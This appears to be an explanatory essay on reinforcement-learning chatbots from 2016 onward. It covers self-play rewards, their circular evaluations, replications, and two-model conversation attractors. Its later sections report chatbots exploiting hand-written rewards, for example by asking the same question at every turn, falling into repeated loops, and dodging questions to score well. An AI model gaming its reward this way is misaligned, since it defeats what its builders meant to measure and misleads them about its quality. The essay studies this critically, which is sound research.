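A chatbot that remembers only two turns and always gives its most probable reply can get stuck in a loop. Those two turns completely determine the next one, so if the same two recur in the same order, the conversation repeats from there. The shortest case is "See you later" answered by "See you later". Sampling replies at random can break the loop, but only if some other reply has a reasonable probability. Li and colleagues attributed the longer cycles they found after training to the limited history. Saleh and colleagues gave their chatbot all the previous turns.

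### Why not Q-learning?

The best-known alternative to policy gradients in 2016 was Q-learning, which DeepMind had used for its Atari programs. Q-learning trains a network to predict the total future reward of each action, and the system takes the action with the highest prediction. Li and colleagues rejected it because they wanted to start from the supervised model. That model outputs probabilities, which can differ from expected rewards by orders of magnitude. For example, a reply with a probability of one in a million might have an expected reward of 0.7. The supervised model's weights are therefore a poor starting point for a network that has to predict rewards. Policy gradient training avoids this problem because the outputs remain probabilities.

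Li's dissertation adds that methods such as Q-learning can become intractable when the possible actions are too numerous or too varied. If each action is a whole utterance, the number of possible actions is unlimited. Q-learning would have to find the best one at every turn, while the policy gradient only needs to sample from them.

The policy also has to choose its replies at random during training. If it always gave its top reply, a tiny change in the weights would usually change nothing and would occasionally replace one reply with another. The expected reward would then change in jumps, and its gradient would not show which way to adjust the weights.

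### What can a copy stand in for?

The chatbot talks to a copy of itself, which can generate as many turns as computing time allows, so training can follow a reply several turns into the future. AlphaGo could learn a great deal from playing against itself because the rules of Go determine which moves are legal and who has won. Chit-chat has no such rules, so training has to score the chatbot's replies with hand-written formulas.

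The partner's behaviour has surprisingly little influence on how a turn is scored. Even the ease-of-answering reward doesn't depend on whether the partner manages to answer, because the frozen supervised model computes it before the partner's turn. The partner's answer affects the score only through the rewards for that answer and later turns. In one conversation that Li and colleagues published, a copy tells the other that it doesn't know what it is saying. The formulas score this remark like any other turn, though it would be a complaint if a person said it.

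A copy also can't react like someone who knows different things or wants something from the conversation. Both speakers learned from the same subtitles, so the partner has learned to continue the odd phrases that the chatbot tends to produce. A person might ask what such a phrase meant, change the subject or leave. People wrote the subtitles, picked the eight dull replies and set the weights, but nobody reacted to anything the chatbot wrote during training. Li and colleagues acknowledge in their error analysis that the system would ideally receive "real rewards from humans".

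Saleh and colleagues also trained in self-play, opening each conversation with a sentence sampled at random from their training data. Their chatbot talked to a copy of itself that stayed the same while it learned. Li and colleagues don't say whether their second copy changed during training. Each side took three turns after the opening, for a total of seven utterances. Saleh and colleagues kept conversations this short because longer ones were more likely to degenerate and wander off topic. The 2016 simulations had been kept to five turns to limit computation, but a bigger computer would not have stopped longer conversations from degenerating. In both cases, the chatbot never practised conversations long enough for a person to notice it repeating the same story.

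Better language models can imitate users more convincingly, but still imperfectly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this in 2026 with conversations between its staff and a coding assistant. A model wrote out each message in full from a summary of the user and of the message, then tried to tell the real conversations from its imitations. More capable models were better at telling them apart, and this ability was improving faster than the ability to write realistic user messages.

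### Two copies of a current model

Current language models can hold a sensible conversation for much longer than the chatbots of 2016 could. But when two copies of a model talk with no task, many of their conversations still end in repetition.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found that two copies of Claude Opus 4 talking to each other would begin with philosophy, move on to thanking each other, and finish with strings of symbols and very few words. The company called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that conversations with different beginnings tend to settle into. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview in Asterisk, the researchers describe their surprise at seeing this pattern in experiments that weren't designed to look for it.

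In 2026, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models, using different wordings of an instruction that the model could act freely. Some conversations began with a small task that the copies had invented for themselves, but this structure faded within a few turns. The most common endings differed between models:

| Model | Typical ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
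| Claude Opus 4.1 | Celebratory affirmations, infinity symbols and emoji | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to end the conversation | 55% |

The spiritual endings disappeared in models from the 4.5 generation onwards, but other loops replaced them. In a published conversation, two copies of Claude Mythos Preview write a sonnet together and then try to say goodbye. One says it will let the next symbol be the last word. The other thanks it, and they keep exchanging goodbyes and emoji. This is the "See you later" loop of 2016 in better prose. The set-up may have partly caused both loops, because neither simulation let a speaker end the conversation by staying silent.

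Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* proposes an explanation that applies to loops on any subject. A model may have a bias towards some topic or tone that is too slight to notice in a single reply. When its output returns as its input, each reply amplifies the bias in the one before. The same process could occur in a chatbot with a slight bias towards farewells. The endings in the table are consistent with this hypothesis but don't test it.

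Copies of a model still drift towards a fixed pattern when they are given a subject to discuss. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models, most of them small, debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a vector and tracked how the vectors changed during each conversation. Debates between copies of the same model started close together and drifted towards a region typical of that model, whatever the topic. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend.

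Ko and Geiping support this with a separation score that is above 1 for every model, but the score is weak evidence. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread within one model's replies, so it is at least 1 even if the two sets of replies coincide. Their repeated runs, which returned to similar regions, are better evidence. A model can also stay in a typical region without repeating itself, by keeping a constant style while saying new things. On a scale from 0 to 1, copies of Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia, averaged 0.84 for agreement and 0.03 for rebuttal, while Grok 4.1 averaged only 0.12 for agreement.

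Two models can fall into repetition even when they aren't copies of each other. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected two separately trained models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2, and gave them only an opening sentence. Of 50 conversations, 35 became repetitive within 25 exchanges. One that began with railway stations at night ended in a list of local shops and services that the speaker liked to visit. Both models sampled their words at random, but this didn't prevent the loops. These were older base models, trained to continue text but not to chat, and each turn was limited to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the result may overstate the problem for current chatbots.

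## Did the trained chatbots do better on their builders' own tests?

On most of the tests that Li and colleagues ran in 2016, the chatbot trained in simulation beat both systems it was developed from, the supervised model and the system that reranks that model's replies by mutual information score. Li and colleagues measured the length and variety of the output automatically, then asked crowdworkers to compare replies and conversations. Some of these tests measure nearly the same things as the reward formulas, so a good result on them may show only that training raised the reward.

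### Length, variety and BLEU

To measure conversation length, Li and colleagues had two copies of each system talk to each other, starting from 1,000 opening messages. A conversation ended when a copy gave a dull reply, which a program detected by looking for eight listed phrases, or when two successive turns by the same speaker shared more than 80 percent of their words. To limit circular conversations, the researchers also stopped every conversation before the eighth turn.

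| System | Average simulated turns | Distinct words per 1,000 words | Distinct word pairs per 1,000 words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 2.68 | 6.2 | 15 | 1.17 |
| Reranked | 3.40 | 11 | 31 | 1.44 |
| Trained in simulation | 4.48 | 17 | 41 | 1.28 |

The trained chatbot kept going for about one turn longer than the reranked system. Two published examples show what the extra turns can contain. After "Where are you going?", the reranked system falls into its farewell loop, and the overlap rule would stop it at the fifth turn, when the first copy repeats "See you later". With the trained chatbot, one copy says it is going to the police station, the other offers to come along, and the first insists that it stay. They reach the seventh turn before one says it doesn't know what the other is talking about. After "How old are you?", the trained chatbot reaches that same sentence at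 the fifth turn, one turn later than the reranked system.

The length measure is circular, because both events that end a test conversation are similar to events that the reward discourages. The ease-of-answering reward is based on a list of eight dull replies, and a test conversation ends when a speaker uses one of eight dull phrases. Li and colleagues don't say whether the two lists are identical, but they describe them in almost the same words. The overlap rule and the information-flow reward both compare a speaker's turn with that speaker's previous turn, though the rule counts shared words and the reward compares vectors. A chatbot that learns to avoid these two events will have longer test conversations even if it doesn't converse any better.

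The rule can also miss bad conversations. "I haven't a clue" is as dull as "I have no idea", but it doesn't end the conversation unless it's on the list. The overlap rule, like the information-flow reward, misses the longer cycles that Li and colleagues found after training. They concede that phrase matching produces both false positives and false negatives, but say it works well in practice.

The measure picks up something besides the training reward, since the reranked system lasted 0.7 turns longer than the supervised model without being trained on a list of dull phrases. But the remaining gain of 1.1 turns can't be credited to the three reward formulas alone, because the trained chatbot had also been through an earlier stage of reinforcement learning on the mutual information score. Li and colleagues give no results for the chatbot after that stage alone, or for versions trained without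 one of the three rewards.

Variety is a fairer test than length, because none of the rewards counts distinct words. The trained chatbot used 2.7 times as many distinct words per thousand as the supervised model and 1.5 times as many as the reranked system. High variety does not guarantee quality, since a program that output random words would score higher than all three. The figure also tends to be lower for systems that write longer replies, because words recur more often as a text grows.

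BLEU, a measure from machine translation, scores a reply from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with the reply in the data. Li and colleagues reported it only in a footnote, for 2,500 message-reply pairs, because researchers dispute whether it tracks the quality of replies at all. They wrote that the trained chatbot did worse, as they expected, because it was no longer trained to reproduce the reply in the data. In their figures, it scored below the reranked system but above the supervised model. All three scores are so close to zero that their order matters little.

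### What the crowdworkers preferred

The crowdworkers compared the trained chatbot with the reranked system on three questions. For two questions, they saw a message with a reply from each system and said which reply was better, or which was easier to respond to. For the third, they chose the better of two simulated five-turn conversations. Three people judged each item, and ties were allowed.

To see how much chance could have contributed, count a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. If w and l are the shares of wins and losses among n items, the average is w − l, and its standard error is:

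√[(w + l − (w − l)²) / n]

For the quality of single replies this gives √[(0.76 − 0.0016) / 500], or 3.9 percentage points.

| Question | Items | Trained chatbot wins | Loses | Tie | Margin in points | Standard error | Margin ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better single reply | 500 | 40% | 36% | 24% | 4 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Easier to answer | 500 | 52% | 23% | 25% | 29 | 3.6 | 7.9 |
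| Better five-turn conversation | 200 | 72% | 12% | 16% | 60 | 4.9 | 12.2 |

This is an approximation, because it treats each item as one independent verdict. If the three judgements of each item counted as separate verdicts, the standard error in the first row would shrink to 2.2 points. The margin would then be 1.8 standard errors, still below the usual threshold of about two. Li and colleagues also concluded that training had not significantly improved the quality of single replies. The other two margins are much too large to be due to chance.

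The result on ease of answering is better evidence than conversation length because people judged it. A formula built from eight dull replies and a frozen model pushed the chatbot towards turns that readers find easier to answer. Part of the reason is that the trained chatbot tends to end its turn with a question. When asked for its full name, the reranked system replied "I have no idea", and the trained one replied "What's yours?". The second reply is very easy to answer, but it dodges the question as much as the first. Li and colleagues didn't test whether adding a stock question to every reply from the reranked system would have worked as well.

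To compare whole conversations, the crowdworkers read conversations each system had with itself. The reranked system lasted 3.4 turns on average before it became dull or repetitive, so many of its five-turn conversations probably contained a visible breakdown, and readers naturally preferred conversations without one. The trained chatbot had also practised under the same conditions, talking to a copy of itself for up to five turns, so the 72 percent shows that readers liked its conversations under those conditions. A person chatting with it would send different messages and may go on for longer.

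### A second team repeats the experiment

At the Harbin Institute of Technology, Wei-Nan Zhang, Lingzhi Li and colleagues re-implemented the 2016 method as a baseline to compare with their own rewards (*Exploring Implicit Feedback for Open Domain Conversation Generation*, 2018). They trained on 44 million pairs of subtitle lines and, separately, on about 376,000 pairs from Twitter. Their test conversations could last up to eight turns.

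| Training | Simulated turns, subtitles | Simulated turns, Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 2.39 | 5.82 |
| 2016 rewards | 4.38 | 7.32 |
| New rewards only | 3.71 | 6.55 |
| 2016 and new rewards together | 4.64 | 7.79 |

Another group, using its own code and a small network of 128 units, increased the length of conversations on subtitles from 2.39 to 4.38 turns, close to the gain that Li and colleagues reported. Variety increased less, with distinct words rising from 2.7 to 3.4 per thousand on subtitles, compared with a rise from 6.2 to 17 in the original experiment.

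Wei-Nan Zhang and colleagues also reused the list of eight dull phrases, so their replication has the same circularity. Used alone, their new rewards gave slightly longer and more varied utterances than the 2016 rewards but shorter conversations. This fits the circularity, because the 2016 rewards were written to discourage dull phrases and the test ends a conversation when one appears. On Twitter, the combined rewards produced conversations so close to the eight-turn limit that the test could hardly have measured any further improvement.

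The new rewards cover stance, sentiment and stalemate. The stance reward is the mutual information score multiplied by a classifier's label for the utterance, which is 1 for a positive stance and 0 for a negative one. The sentiment reward multiplies the same score by a label from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The stalemate reward is high when a detector gives a low probability that the utterance will stall the conversation, with a small deduction for words from a list of twelve. The three rewards are weighted 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and added together, and the final reward is the average of this sum and the 2016 reward.

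The stance and sentiment formulas have the wrong sign as printed, because the mutual information score they use is never positive. If the score is −10, a very positive utterance gets a sentiment reward of −20 and a very negative one gets +20. A negative utterance gets an even higher reward if it is less coherent. A chatbot trained on these formulas would learn to be rude and irrelevant. But the trained chatbot's sample conversation is full of thanks and compliments, so the program probably used a different formula from the one in the paper.

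Three judges also chatted with the trained systems, each holding 25 conversations with a chatbot trained on the 2016 rewards and 25 with one trained on the combined rewards. The judges didn't know which was which and could stop whenever they liked. Conversations with both chatbots started from the same sentences.

| Average over the live chats | 2016 rewards | Combined rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 0 to 4 | 1.97 | 2.30 |
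| Fluency, from 0 to 2 | 1.26 | 1.53 |
| Turns before the judge stopped | 8.84 | 11.53 |
| Words per chatbot utterance | 2.92 | 3.42 |

A satisfaction score of 2 means neutral, so the chatbot trained on the 2016 rewards scored very slightly on the dissatisfied side. The chatbot trained on the combined rewards did better on every measure, but only three people gave the ratings, and one judge with strong tastes could account for much of a difference of 0.33. Wei-Nan Zhang and colleagues don't report the spread of the ratings or break them down by judge, so we can't check this. They also left the supervised model out of the live chats, so the ratings don't show whether training on the 2016 rewards made the chatbot more or less pleasant to talk to.

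The same two chatbots looked much more alike in single replies. When three judges compared their answers to 150 messages from each dataset, between 73 and 78 percent of the comparisons were ties. The chatbot trained with the combined rewards won by 3 to 9 percentage points. By the approximation used above, these margins are about one standard error on subtitles and two on Twitter.

### Coherence as the only reward

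Hainan Zhang, Yanyan Lan and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Coherence for Sequence to Sequence Model in Dialogue Generation*, used a narrower reward, the coherence between a message and its reply. Their chatbots answered one message at a time, with no simulated conversation. The team tried four measures of coherence. The simplest was the cosine between the average word vectors of the two texts. Two others used neural networks trained to tell real replies from randomly chosen ones.

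The fourth used two encoder-decoder models, one writing replies to messages and the other writing messages to fit replies. The reward for a reply was the log-probability that the second model gave to the original message. This is the backward term of the 2016 coherence reward, except that both models keep learning and each supplies the other's reward. A baseline used a frozen backward model, as Li and colleagues had.

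Before training, Hainan Zhang and colleagues checked whether coherence agrees with human judgement, a step missing from the 2016 work. Three computer science students graded generated replies to 300 messages from Weibo, a Chinese social network. The average cosine, in percent, was as follows:

| Grade | Meaning | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not fluent, or illogical | 60.19 |
| 2 | Fluent but unrelated | 57.39 |
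| 3 | Weakly related and generic | 60.30 |
| 4 | Strongly related | 62.06 |
| 5 | Strongly related and like a real person | 66.41 |

They read this as agreement, and the cosine does rise with the grade from grade 2 upwards. But the worst replies score almost the same as those in the middle, so a low cosine does not reliably identify broken sentences. A reply can also score well by repeating words from the message. One of the trained networks, rewarded by a matching model that detects similar words, answered a post about a dunk by the basketball player Dwyane Wade with "Wade, Wade, Wade".

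Training on coherence raised the human grades on both Weibo and film subtitles:

| System | Average grade, Weibo | Average grade, subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with attention | 2.78 | 2.75 |
| Mutual information | 2.92 | 2.94 |
| Trained on cosine | 3.08 | 3.02 |
| Trained on a frozen backward model | 3.20 | 3.12 |
| Trained on a backward model that keeps learning | 3.30 | 3.20 |

These grades give some support to the coherence part of the 2016 reward. The chatbot trained with a frozen backward model scored about 0.4 higher than the supervised model on both datasets. On Weibo, the share of strongly related replies rose from 36 to 54 percent. Continuing to train the backward model added only about 0.1 more. If the graders saw 300 replies from each system, as in the preliminary check, the standard error of a difference between two averages on Weibo would be about 0.1. The gain over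 the supervised model would then be about four standard errors, and the further gain from continuing to train the backward model would be about one.

The grading scale favours the reward, however, because the difference between a 2 and a 4 is whether the reply relates to the message, which is what the training aimed at. The scale doesn't measure whether the reader would want to continue the conversation. The graders also agreed less on subtitles than on Weibo. Their kappa (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was between 0.25 and 0.38 on subtitles and between 0.42 and 0.52 on Weibo.

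### A reward for getting to know each other

In *Know More about Each Other*, Bao, He and colleagues at Baidu (2019) returned to simulated conversations but gave each speaker a short profile to talk about. The profiles come from the PersonaChat conversations and consist of sentences such as "i like to ski". At each turn, the policy chooses a sentence from the profiles, and a decoder turns it into a reply. Reinforcement learning changes only the choice of sentence. It leaves the decoder as it was after training on human conversations, because earlier work had suggested that training the decoder on rewards harms its language.

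The profiles let researchers measure information directly. A program uses keywords to decide which profile sentences each turn expresses. The informativeness of a conversation is the share of profile sentences expressed by the end, minus a penalty for each repetition. Suppose there are five sentences, and four turns express the first, the third, the first again and the fourth. Coverage is 3/5 and the penalty for repetition is 1/5, so informativeness is 0.4. Unlike the information-flow reward of 2016, this formula takes the whole conversation into account, and a sudden change to an unrelated subject adds nothing to the score unless the subject is in a profile.

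A neural network scores each turn's coherence from 0 to 1, based on the conversation so far and the profiles. The total reward is the unweighted sum of these scores and the conversation's informativeness score. Over eight turns, coherence can contribute up to 8, while informativeness can contribute at most 1.

For comparison, Bao and colleagues applied the 2016 rewards to KG-Net, a supervised model that also uses the profiles. The result was worse than KG-Net without any reinforcement learning:

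| System | Distinct words per 1,000 | Distinct word pairs per 1,000 | Use of profile words (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Net, supervised | 21 | 92 | 0.169 |
| KG-Net with 2016 rewards | 12 | 49 | 0.094 |
| New method | 21 | 97 | 0.205 |

F1 combines the share of profile words that appear in the conversation with the share of the conversation's words that come from the profiles. Its fall is unsurprising, because the 2016 rewards don't take the profiles into account. The fall in variety is more damaging, since variety had risen in both earlier experiments with these rewards. In a published sample, a speaker asked about work repeats the word "chef" a dozen times, and the partner calls this interesting. Bao and colleagues suspect that the updates to the decoder caused such sentences. However, they were testing a rival method and may have tuned it less carefully than their own.

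For each comparison, crowdworkers then read 100 pairs of simulated eight-turn conversations, and a majority vote of three workers decided each pair. The new method beat the 2016 rewards by 79 to 12, with 9 ties, and plain KG-Net by 65 to 17, with 18 ties. Nobody compared the 2016 rewards with plain KG-Net directly, but the new method's margin was 19 points larger against the 2016 rewards, which suggests that those rewards had made KG-Net worse. By the same approximation as before, that difference is about 1.9 standard errors, so this is not a firm result.

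Judges were told to base their overall verdict on information exchange and coherence together, the two ingredients of the new reward. The winning conversations could still be odd. In one, a speaker whose profile describes a single woman who wants to be a chef asks about pets and says in the same turn that she is a stay-at-home mom. But the team checked its reward against the verdicts and found a correlation of 0.62, higher than for variety (0.44 for words and 0.49 for word pairs) or F1 (0.44). The check used only comparisons between the new method and KG-Net.

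### What readers can and cannot judge

Apart from the 150 live chats, people in all these experiments judged text from conversations they had taken no part in, which researchers call static evaluation. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) says this method is popular because reading an excerpt takes less time and labour than holding a conversation. Raters usually judge a single reply to a fixed context. The builders choose the contexts, and *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) warns that how they assemble the test set biases the result, even if static evaluation may be good enough for comparing models.

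A single reply can hide the faults that the 2016 rewards were meant to fix. Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, give the example of a chatbot that answers "you're weird" with "i'm sorry", which is a reasonable reply on its own. In a live chat, the same chatbot responded to a user's sadness with "no" and then apologised repeatedly, whatever the user wrote. A reader who sees only one apology cannot tell that the chatbot says little else.

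Readers also disagree with one another. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues had people compare pairs of single replies, 27 to 39 percent of the verdicts were ties, and the median kappa was only 0.18 on film dialogue and 0.12 on Reddit conversations. This disagreement can't explain a margin like 72 to 12, but it makes small differences hard to detect, which is a reason for caution about a result like 40 to 36.

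*Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) tested whether outside readers rate conversations the same way as the people who took part in them. Participants acted out an emotional situation with one of four chatbots and then rated the conversation, and outside readers rated the same texts. For individual conversations, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.32. When the ratings were averaged for each chatbot, the correlation was 0.97, although the rankings agreed less well, at 0.61. The readers noticed that some chatbots were better than others, but their ratings missed an effect of whether the situation was happy or sad, which was clear in the participants' ratings.

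Readers can thus identify a clearly better system, at least when they read a conversation with a person. The largest margin in the 2016 experiment, 72 to 12, came from conversations between copies of the chatbot, so there was no human participant whose opinion could be compared with the readers'.

Simulated conversations can nevertheless predict what people will think of a chatbot. Ghandeharioun and colleagues combined measures of sentiment, similarity of meaning and engagement into one score, weighted to predict the ratings people gave after live chats. They then let each chatbot talk to itself and scored the result, using weights fitted without any ratings of that chatbot. Across chatbots, the score correlated with live ratings of quality at above 0.7. They advise against using the score as a training reward when a chatbot talks only to itself, and recommend a fixed copy or a different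 chatbot as the partner. Li and colleagues had no live ratings, so they had not checked the weights in their reward, or the rule that ended their test conversations, against the opinions of people who had talked to the chatbot.

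## How did chatbots exploit the rewards?

A chatbot exploits a reward when it raises the measured score without improving the quality its builders wanted to measure. All three formulas from 2016 allow this. But a chatbot may never learn an exploit that its formula allows, because training only reinforces replies that the policy happens to sample. Arithmetic is enough to work out which exploits are possible, but evidence of what the chatbots did has to come from their published conversations.

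### What would earn the most

The ease-of-answering reward is high when the frozen supervised model gives low probabilities to eight dull replies. Those that Li and colleagues quote all begin with "I". Once a reply has begun "I have no", the next word is probably "idea" whatever the previous turn was, so a turn can affect the first word more than the later ones. If a turn makes "I" ten times less probable as the first word and changes nothing else, the score rises by 0.58 for a four-word dull reply and by 0.29 for an eight-word one. Turns that call for a different opening, such as "Thank you", "See you later" and yes-or-no questions, should therefore score well.

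The information-flow reward has no upper limit and depends only on a speaker's last two turns. A speaker who alternates between two sentences with a cosine similarity of 0.05 scores 3.00 on every turn, while a speaker who develops a subject, with a cosine similarity of 0.5 between turns, scores only 0.69.

The coherence reward reaches its maximum of zero when the reply is certain given the last two turns and the partner's last turn is certain given the reply. Stock exchanges such as "Thank you" and "You're welcome" come closest because each line is predictable from the other. Two chatbots could do well on all three rewards by repeating a short cycle of stock exchanges in which neither says the same thing twice in a row.

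In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues tested similar hand-written scores at high weights. They added a weighted bonus to the log-probability of each candidate word as the chatbot wrote, without using reinforcement learning. One bonus favoured words close in meaning to the partner's last message. At a weight of 5, the chatbot answered a question about getting coffee with "I do, usually at starbucks." At a weight of 11, it answered with a list of drinks. A strong bonus for question words produced "What???????", and a strong bonus for rare words produced a string of unrelated words from several languages.

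The published conversations from 2016 contain nothing this extreme. Li and colleagues give no figures for the rewards their chatbot earned, so it is unclear how close it came to the highest possible scores.

### Loops, new topics and questions

Li and colleagues' error analysis includes a conversation in which one copy of the chatbot asks "How old are you?", the other answers "Twelve. What's your name?", and the first says "Daniel." The second copy then asks "How old are you?", and the two repeat the same three lines with the roles swapped.

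This loop is very nearly the circle that the formulas favour. Because two speakers take turns going through three lines, each copy says all three before it repeats one. It therefore never says the same thing twice in a row and avoids the information-flow penalty. A copy first repeats itself after six turns, but the training conversations had at most five, so even a penalty that covered everything a speaker had said would never have applied to this loop during training. A penalty for repeating either speaker's lines would have applied from the fourth line.

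The reward contributes to such loops, along with the policy's two-turn memory, which Li and colleagues blame. With a longer memory, the policy would have the information it needs to leave the loop, but this reward would still give it no incentive to do so.

The loop would probably also have reached the seven-turn limit on the paper's test of conversation length, well above the trained chatbot's average. It contains none of the dull phrases quoted in the paper, and a speaker's successive turns hardly overlap.

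The chatbot also sometimes switched to a less relevant topic, which is expected from a reward that rises when a speaker's turns have nothing in common. Li and colleagues give no example or count of these switches and don't report how often the supervised model changed the subject, so training with this reward may not have caused all of them.

The trained chatbot tended to hand the conversation back by ending its turn with a question. In a random sample of nine replies, it did so four times and the reranked system did so once. The ease-of-answering reward is the obvious cause, but it doesn't explain all four questions equally well. One was just "Why?", in response to "I don't want to go home tonight," and Li and colleagues had considered "Why?" too hard to answer to serve as an opening message.

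### One reward at a time

Saleh and colleagues trained separate chatbots on five rewards, which makes it easier to connect each reward with its effects. The right-hand column of the table follows from the rewards' definitions and doesn't describe what the chatbots did.

| Reward | How a reply earns it | What would maximise it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | It contains a question word and a question mark | "What?" at every turn |
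| Sentiment | A classifier associates it with positive emoji | The most cheerful sentence available, at every turn |
| Toxicity | A classifier considers it unlikely to be toxic | Any harmless sentence, relevant or not |
| Repetition | It avoids words from the chatbot's earlier turns | A new subject at every turn |
| Similarity | Its vector is close to that of the user's message | An exact copy of the message |

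The repetition reward ignores question words and very common words, so if a chatbot kept asking "What do you do for fun?", probably only "fun" would count as repetition.

All the chatbots started from VHRED, a recurrent dialogue model that samples a hidden vector for each utterance before generating its words. Saleh and colleagues trained one chatbot per reward with ordinary REINFORCE, which adjusts the probability of each word. They trained another with their method, VHRL, which also applies the reward to the choice of hidden vector, so it can change the utterance as a whole.

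When trained on the question reward, REINFORCE quickly learned to ask the same question over and over, and it scored higher on that reward than VHRL did.

A simplified policy with three possible replies shows how this can happen. Suppose it asks "What do you do for fun?" 30 percent of the time, asks "Where are you from?" 10 percent of the time, and makes a statement otherwise. A question earns 1 and a statement earns 0, so the average reward is 0.4. On average, the policy gradient changes a reply's score in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. This gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the first question, 0.06 for the second and −0.24 for the statement. The first question gains three times as much as the second only because the policy samples it three times as often. Repeating the calculation in small steps gives these probabilities:

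| Stage of training | "What do you do for fun?" | "Where are you from?" | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Later | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Later still | 95% | 4% | 1% |

Both questions earn the same reward, yet the second becomes rarer than it was at the start. A real network chooses its words one at a time, so its training will proceed differently, but the question reward does not favour variety.

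The published conversations for the other rewards come from VHRL and are odd in milder ways. The toxicity chatbot answered an insult by saying it was in its sunroom a lot, which is harmless but irrelevant. The repetition chatbot introduced itself as a reservoir engineer, then announced its first day of vacation. These replies fit the right-hand column of the first table, but VHRED also changed the subject abruptly before any reinforcement learning.

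Saleh and colleagues checked the toxicity reward by counting swear words in replies to 10,000 test messages. Swear words appeared in 1.5 percent of VHRED's replies, and training on the reward cut that rate by more than two thirds, so the chatbot had not simply learned harmless-looking wording that fooled the classifier.

### The longest chats and the lowest ratings

Saleh and colleagues then let crowdworkers chat with the ten chatbots about anything they liked. After at least three turns, a worker could stop and rate the chatbot from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity and contingency (how much its replies depended on what the worker had written).

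| Reward and training method | Total | Chat length | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question, VHRL | 14.14 | 11.68 | 3.27 | 4.86 | 4.47 | 2.88 |
| Repetition, VHRL | 13.12 | 10.66 | 3.00 | 4.39 | 4.41 | 2.84 |
| Toxicity, VHRL | 12.82 | 11.32 | 2.76 | 4.58 | 4.34 | 2.64 |
| Sentiment, REINFORCE | 12.43 | 11.02 | 2.80 | 4.55 | 3.90 | 2.43 |
| Sentiment, VHRL | 12.28 | 11.12 | 2.72 | 4.30 | 4.32 | 2.50 |
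| Similarity, REINFORCE | 12.10 | 12.36 | 2.71 | 4.20 | 3.86 | 2.73 |
| Toxicity, REINFORCE | 11.98 | 10.74 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 4.06 | 2.55 |
| Repetition, REINFORCE | 11.92 | 11.52 | 2.74 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 2.30 |
| Similarity, VHRL | 11.14 | 11.56 | 2.51 | 3.92 | 3.67 | 2.22 |
| Question, REINFORCE | **9.80** | **12.98** | 2.39 | 4.08 | 2.45 | 2.31 |

The chatbot that kept asking one question had the lowest total score, mainly because it scored 2.45 on diversity, while every other chatbot scored at least 3.67. Its fluency score was ordinary, which would make sense if the repeated question was well formed.

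The totals in the table are as printed, but they are 1.2 to 1.6 points lower than the sums of the four ratings. Ranking the chatbots by those sums would swap only the two sentiment chatbots. The REINFORCE question chatbot would still be last, at 11.23, and the VHRL question chatbot would still be first, at 15.48.

The original table also has no error bars. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) offers a rough guide, with margins of ±1.4 to ±1.8 on the totals of a similar study with five ratings. If the margins here were about as wide, the 4.3-point gap between the two question chatbots would be too large to attribute to chance, but the 1.3-point gap between the two lowest chatbots could be due to chance.

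The REINFORCE question chatbot had the lowest rating and the longest chats. Saleh and colleagues measured chat length as a sign of engagement, and Gao and colleagues had named the number of turns as the natural reward for chit-chat. In this study, that reward would have been highest for the chatbot people liked least. The correlation between total rating and chat length is −0.56 across all ten chatbots, but −0.08 without the REINFORCE question chatbot, so length and rating were almost unrelated among the other nine. Its chats were probably long partly because a question calls for an answer, as Schegloff and Sacks described, so the user always has something to type.

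### Is asking questions exploitation?

A chatbot that asks the same question whatever the user writes is exploiting its reward. It is harder to say whether the 2016 chatbot was doing so when it ended its turns with questions. The ease-of-answering reward was meant to make turns easier to answer, and the crowdworkers judged its turns easier to answer.

People also tend to like those who ask them questions. *Does It Matter What I Say?*, a study of how people react to being left out of a conversation, cites research in which asking questions signalled responsiveness and made the speaker more likeable. This held in natural conversations and in an experiment that varied the number of questions. *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers* found that people who asked more follow-up questions had partners who responded faster, although this is only a correlation.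 In tests by See and colleagues, chatbots were most engaging when their rate of question-asking was about 66 percent, more than twice the rate in human conversations.

A follow-up question depends on what the other person has just said. "I'm 16, why are you asking?" answers the question and then asks the reason for it, whereas "What's yours?" only dodges the request for a full name. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning For Modeling Chit-Chat Dialog With Discrete Attributes*, Sankar and Ravi (2019) trained a chatbot on the ease-of-answering reward alone. They are more tolerant of dodging, and suggest that "why do you ask?" could be a better reply to "how old are you?" than a straightforward answer, because it keeps the conversation engaging. That may be true of one exchange, but the habit can backfire over a longer conversation, as it did in the loop about Daniel, where the closing question "What's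 your name?" makes the copies repeat the exchange.

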